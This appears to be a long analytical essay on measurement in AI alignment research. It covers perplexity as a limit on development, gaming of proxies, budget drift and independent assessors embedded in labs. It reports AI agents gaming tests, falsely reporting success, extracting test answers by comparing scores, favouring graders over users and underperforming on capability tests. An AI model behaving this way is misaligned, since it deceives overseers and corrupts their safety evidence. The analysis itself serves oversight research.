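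The third premise treats the two kinds of problem as separate, but they may not be. Dai acknowledged an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that work on current models can build the knowledge needed for harder problems later. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the methods people use on visible problems often make the hidden ones worse. His main example was training models on human feedback, presumably because a model can learn to get good ratings while its faults stay hidden. However, Wentworth was suspicious of Dai's reasoning because Dai was objecting to a good thing on the grounds that other people would respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form.

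The fourth premise is plausible, but a neglected problem isn't always important, and some may be neglected for good reason. Commenters repeatedly asked for examples of neglected problems. Dai had left them out of the post, thinking readers would probably dismiss them as unreal, and later listed them in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025). Visible problems can also be easier to solve. One commenter argued that the best time to work on a danger is just before it arrives, when researchers can reproduce it in a test model and try remedies.

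Despite these objections, Dai's argument still applies when a company is waiting for a solution, a hidden problem remains, and someone would use the extra time to work on it. The McNamara fallacy and Campbell's law don't cover such cases, because the harm doesn't require a bad measure. Suppose a lab won't release a model until it passes an honesty test, and researchers make it truly stop lying. The score is accurate, but the lab no longer has a reason to wait, even though the model may still mislead people by staying silent.

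A comment under Dai's second post says that alignment work at AI labs will "almost by definition" concern visible problems. It makes exceptions for people who can explain why their work is different, or who are trying to make hidden problems visible to colleagues. A lab could act on this without accepting Dai's whole argument, by paying some staff to look for problems its tests don't cover.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

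In November 2026, perplexity, the measure that Marks had held up as trustworthy, became a candidate for a job it had never done before. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is

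loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

where *n* is the number of tokens in a test text and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.69 it is about 2, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026) explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods for giving models particular skills draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. A test of a particular skill can only detect abilities that someone has thought of, while perplexity might give warning of others. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what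 they will be.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Pachocki also proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

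### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but finds three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) sets out these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

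Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The loss is also easy to manipulate, because a developer could change the training in ways that raise the loss without making the model less able. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

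The last two objections correspond to the two parts of Campbell's law. Manipulating the loss would corrupt the indicator, and moving effort into reinforcement learning would distort the development that the limit was supposed to control. Perplexity is useful in research partly because a developer who fakes a good result only fools itself. A limit would give developers a new reason to manipulate the measure, because they would gain by appearing worse than they were, much as Soviet factory directors gained by not beating the plan by much.

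Kaplan's first objection is different, because a measure can miss half of what matters even if nobody responds to it. That would become the McNamara fallacy if the labs then treated the missing half as unimportant, but Pachocki didn't. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), his own list of difficulties includes advances outside pretraining and the problem of comparing labs.

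No limit exists yet, so Kaplan is predicting corruption and distortion and hasn't observed either. The prediction that effort would shift to later training is plausible, because later training already works. A reading of OpenAI's graph in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the progress therefore came from later training.

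Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress a limit would miss. Open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models (95% range 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading labs, a limit would cut the pace of progress by about half at most, and probably by less, because labs that couldn't improve pretraining would work harder on other ways to improve their models.

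### Is any other measure harder to game?

Different ways of splitting text into tokens make the comparison between labs unfair even if everyone is honest. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One splits the passage into 1,200 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.75, while the other splits it into 1,500, so its loss per token is 0.60. A limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, and OpenAI staff said that adjusting for the difference wouldn't be hard. The difference gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike a limit that doesn't adjust for it, although Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's own models doesn't depend on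 it.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Zach Stein-Perlman raised a similar objection in a comment on Manheim's post, arguing that developers could easily raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Manheim, who had earlier helped classify the variants of Goodhart's law, agreed that sabotage would be trivial but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. Larsen and colleagues also prefer a concrete number to a promise to write a convincing safety argument. They would accept a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme, though they think other ways of slowing development would work better.

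凤凰网 reports that Kaplan also wants labs to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, plans to watch how much of model development is done by AI and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. These measures cover what perplexity leaves out, and the capability measure would reveal a developer's shift of effort into reinforcement learning. But a limit based on these measures would give developers a reason to game them too. A developer could train a model to do badly on the capability test, or count AI's contribution to its research in a way that understated it.

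Marks's success rate would face the same pressure if a lab had to reach 90% before releasing a model. The lab could reach 90% by building better tools or by choosing test models with easier faults. If researchers use the rate only to decide which tool to improve next, choosing easy test models would waste their time. Once a release depends on the rate, someone outside the team should choose the test models.

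## Does the argument from armies and schools carry over to AI labs?

People who expect research drift in AI labs because of what happened in armies, schools and universities are relying on five premises:

1. Alignment measures are partial proxies for what researchers care about.
2. AI labour is most productive where someone can score the results.
3. Labs divide people and computing power according to those scores.
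4. Work without a score therefore shrinks relative to its importance.
5. Nobody corrects the error in time to prevent serious harm.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they all are would be about 33%. There is good evidence that alignment measures are partial, but almost none about how labs divide their alignment budgets.

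### Why many proxies may not add up

Almost everyone agrees that each measure of alignment is incomplete. Using several benchmarks worked better than using one in the experiments with automated researchers, but Bowkis and colleagues explain why a large collection of results can still mislead.

They imagine a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps people find out whether the next one is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims. The research ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new system is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the lab deploys the system, which then helps to assess its successor. Someone therefore has to combine many results into one number, and those results aren't independent, because the agents share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the human reviewers share biases,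 and many of the papers rest on the same assumptions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab initially puts the chance that its model is scheming at 50%, and that each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing, the probability is about 10%, a hundred times higher. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change it. Reviewers who checked the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

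Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes in agents' research to be harder to find than mistakes in people's. Training agents to win human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the test is about. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. The prediction that people will miss later errors is plausible, but it is an extrapolation, because they can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

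### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a theory of why AI would favour measurable work. The economists argue that whether people can measure a task will matter more than the old division between routine and skilled work. Their model compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power grows, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and falls much more slowly. When both costs are low, people can safely leave the task to AI agents. When automation is cheap but verification is too expensive, companies are tempted to use unchecked output, which may satisfy the measure without doing what people wanted.

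The model fits the early spread of AI. The first products to catch on generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. But the model is a theory, and this pattern is weak support for it because it was already known when the model was proposed.

The theory suggests that unscored alignment research could grow in volume while becoming less reliable, which is a different danger from simple neglect. In minutes, an agent can write a plausible essay on the behavior of much more capable models, but too few people can tell whether the essay is right. If reliability did fall, anyone who judged the research by counting projects or pages would still think it was going well.

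Some evidence from inside a lab suggests that AI labour is productive where feedback is quick. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports its investigation in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

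Developers can test a more capable model as soon as they have trained it, so this result supports the premise. It doesn't show how much AI speeds up vaguer work, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The nearest evidence on vaguer work is from TASTE, where most models did poorly at choosing between safety proposals.

More work can also become measurable. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to turn more of the world into data, which would let agents automate more. Marks's auditing game does this for one alignment problem by scoring the search for hidden faults with a success rate. Each new measure gives agents more useful work, but it is also another partial proxy that somebody has to check.

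### What labs disclose about their budgets

No public figures seem to show how any lab divides its alignment budget between work with a score and work without one. The closest is Anthropic's estimate that safety work as a whole took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three measures of AI development, including how a lab allocates its computing power.

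This is more than most companies disclose, but it covers one lab for one week. We also can't detect drift within safety research from the total alone, because the figure would still be 6% if Anthropic moved half its safety computing from open-ended questions to benchmarks.

OpenAI has published a figure for the extra computing that its new safety monitoring needs, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The figure doesn't show which research questions OpenAI pays people to study.

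Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting models by optimising their output. Most of them belong to the teams that prepare models for release. This work produces frequent scores, so the number of people doing it is consistent with labs favouring what they can measure. But a company would need these people to make a usable product even if its managers had no preference for measurable work. Arb's survey also mostly covers legible work, so it can't show how many employees pursue questions that never produce a paper.

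According to the title of a 2025 update listed by Arb, Google DeepMind got negative results when it tested sparse autoencoders on "downstream tasks", meaning practical uses, and gave research on them lower priority. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. This is an example of test results influencing research, but dropping a method that performs badly in use may well be good management.

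Testimony from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also counts against the premise. Arb quotes him as saying that he very rarely gets to decide what anyone works on, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Altman may have exaggerated, and researchers who choose freely can still concentrate on problems with good benchmarks. But if he is roughly right, drift at OpenAI would come more from researchers' own tastes and ambitions than from managers relying on metrics.

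Labs could keep better records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every AI company log the hours and type of work for each of its computing jobs, and publish totals. They want the data to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they mainly need to separate capability research from everything else. If a lab also labeled each job with its research direction, it could use the same log to look for drift.

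### The 100 hours again, with AI

Even if labs reward scored work, people may end up with more time for work that isn't scored. Wen and colleagues argue that alignment research has many more promising directions than researchers, so time spent on well-specified problems takes researchers away from the "vaguer, riskier bets" that most need human judgement. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can work on these bets instead. They could also give agents the measurable parts of a vague project, such as finding out which details of a method affect its performance.

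Whether the change is good overall depends on how the two kinds of work combine. In the earlier example, a researcher divided 100 hours between measured and unmeasured work, and the value was the square root of the product of the two. Suppose AI makes the measured hours ten times as productive:

value = √(10 × measured hours × unmeasured hours)

An even split is now worth about 158, up from 50, and a split of 90 measured hours to 10 unmeasured hours is worth about 95. The best split is still 50/50 because the extra productivity multiplies the value of every split by the same factor.

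A manager who let the hours shift to 90/10 would have little reason to worry, because measured output would have risen from 50 to 900 and true value from 50 to 95. But an even split would have produced 63 points more true value. Drift can therefore happen while alignment research as a whole improves, and comparing this year's results with last year's would not reveal it.

Other assumptions lead to very different advice. The table compares this case with two others. In the first, the two kinds of work are substitutes, so the value is the average of the two outputs. In the second, neither kind can replace the other at all, so the value is the smaller of the two outputs.

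| Measured / unmeasured hours | Each helps the other | Substitutes | Neither can replace the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50, before AI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 / 50, with AI | 158 | 275 | 50 |
| 90 / 10, with AI | 95 | 455 | 10 |
| 10 / 90, with AI | 95 | 95 | 90 |

If measured and unmeasured work are substitutes, the researcher should move every hour to measured work. If neither can replace the other, AI adds nothing when hours are split evenly, and the researcher should move most of them to unmeasured work. Kwa, a METR researcher, discusses this kind of bottleneck in a post about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's engineers. According to a comment on the post, if the work that AI doesn't speed up took half the time before, faster coding can at most double the output of code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

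The dispute is therefore about whether scored work can replace unscored work. Adding benchmarks made the automated researchers' gains more reliable, which suggests that it partly can, although choosing those benchmarks was itself unscored work.

Wen and colleagues predict that people will spend more hours on vague problems once agents take over the well-specified ones. To confirm this, a lab would need to record the hours people spend on each research direction before and after agents arrive. It should track computing power separately, because freeing people's time doesn't free computing power, and the agents use some themselves. It should also ask researchers how important they consider each direction, since a smaller share of hours or computing power is a problem only if the work still matters as much.

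Researchers could easily spend the freed hours on other things. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, and reading them all at 15 minutes each would take a person about 400 hours. Wen and colleagues say they spend far less time checking agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. But they expect the ideas to become harder to understand if agents pursue only the score, and they suggest training agents to make their work understandable.

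### How agents differ from officers and teachers

Unlike the officers in Vietnam, AI agents have no careers to protect, and they leave much fuller records. Wen and colleagues point out that agents' logs contain every dead end, whereas scientists usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed. A lab can also rerun its agents with a different score, or with none, to see what changes, while the army could not fight 1967 again without the body count. The lab can also apply an existing method to a newly written test.

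These differences make gaming easier to study, but they do less to prevent drift. Managers still decide which problems the agents work on, and career incentives can still influence those decisions. Logs only record the agents' work on the problems they were assigned, so they don't show which problems were never assigned.

Other differences make the problem worse. Agents search quickly and don't need ambition to find a loophole. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by submitting their predictions twice, with one answer changed, and comparing the scores. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

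Copies of a model are also likely to miss the same things. In a school of 50 teachers, a few will probably refuse to drill pupils for the test or will notice that something is wrong. Fifty copies of one model provide much less of this protection. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI produces false confidence when both systems share blind spots. If agents later design the benchmarks as well, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, a hidden flaw in one benchmark would affect all the research that relied on it.

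Finally, a lab can train the agent itself on the score. A teacher who drills pupils for one exam may dislike doing it and stop when the exam changes, but training can give a model a more general habit of pleasing whoever grades it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's joint work with OpenAI, in which models could increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. A research agent with that habit might look for the easiest way to satisfy the grader on problems it had never seen.

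### Would anyone notice in time?

Scientists have often corrected large mistakes, but slowly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which physicists once thought light travelled. Most 19th-century physicists accepted it without good evidence. They gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The wrong theory harmed nobody in the meantime, and physicists could keep testing. But if a lab wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe, the first clear evidence of the mistake may be the harm the system does.

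This argument applies most directly to the decision to deploy a system. A budget is easier to correct, since a lab that has neglected a research direction can fund it again next year, though by then it may lack people who know how to do the work. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which automating routine tasks removes the jobs where future experts would have learned to judge the results. If a lab handed all its scored experiments to agents to free people for harder questions, those people could lose the work that would have trained them.

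Faster progress also leaves labs less time to notice that a measure has become misleading. If METR's central estimate is right, an annual budget review at Anthropic now covers about as much model improvement as two annual reviews used to. Labs can still correct such errors. Anthropic's staff noticed that a good score on the blackmail test was misleading, but they had a broader audit to compare it with.

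Labs could practice judging research without waiting for a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in the agents' training data. A lab could test its managers similarly by showing them notes from halfway through several finished projects and asking which they would have continued. This would give them feedback on ordinary research decisions, though not on predictions about systems that don't exist yet.

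### Outside assessors inside the labs

Labs have recently begun to let in outsiders who might notice what the staff miss. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto their publications.

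METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. Its staff spent over eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but disagrees with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thinks those models may already have crossed. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date.

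Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions had affected its report and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, each with a narrower assignment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

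| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed | The first phase covers one large training run |
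| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming by models) | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's assignment is the most useful for finding out how incomplete the proxies are. For six weeks from early December, its staff can compare selected evaluations with a large number of transcripts and with the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A lab also has a reason to choose better benchmarks if it knows an outsider will examine them.

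Critics say the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even with access, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns, such work may not achieve much if it has little influence on a company's decisions.

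None of OpenAI's announced assignments appears to cover how the company divides its alignment research. The assessors could find that a deception test is poor or that a monitor missed an incident, but neither would show that a research direction had lost its staff because it had no test. METR has already seen headcount and computing data at Anthropic, so it may be better able to investigate this. It could ask how many people and how much computing power each direction gets every quarter, whether the direction has a score, and how important the researchers consider it.

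If assessors published such figures, a lab could improve them by relabelling benchmark work as open-ended research. Dean and Larsen expect companies to look for similar loopholes in any scheme that limits computing for capability research. The simplest check would be to ask researchers privately what they are working on and what they have stopped working on. The restrictions on talking to employees are therefore a bigger obstacle to detecting drift than to testing a model.
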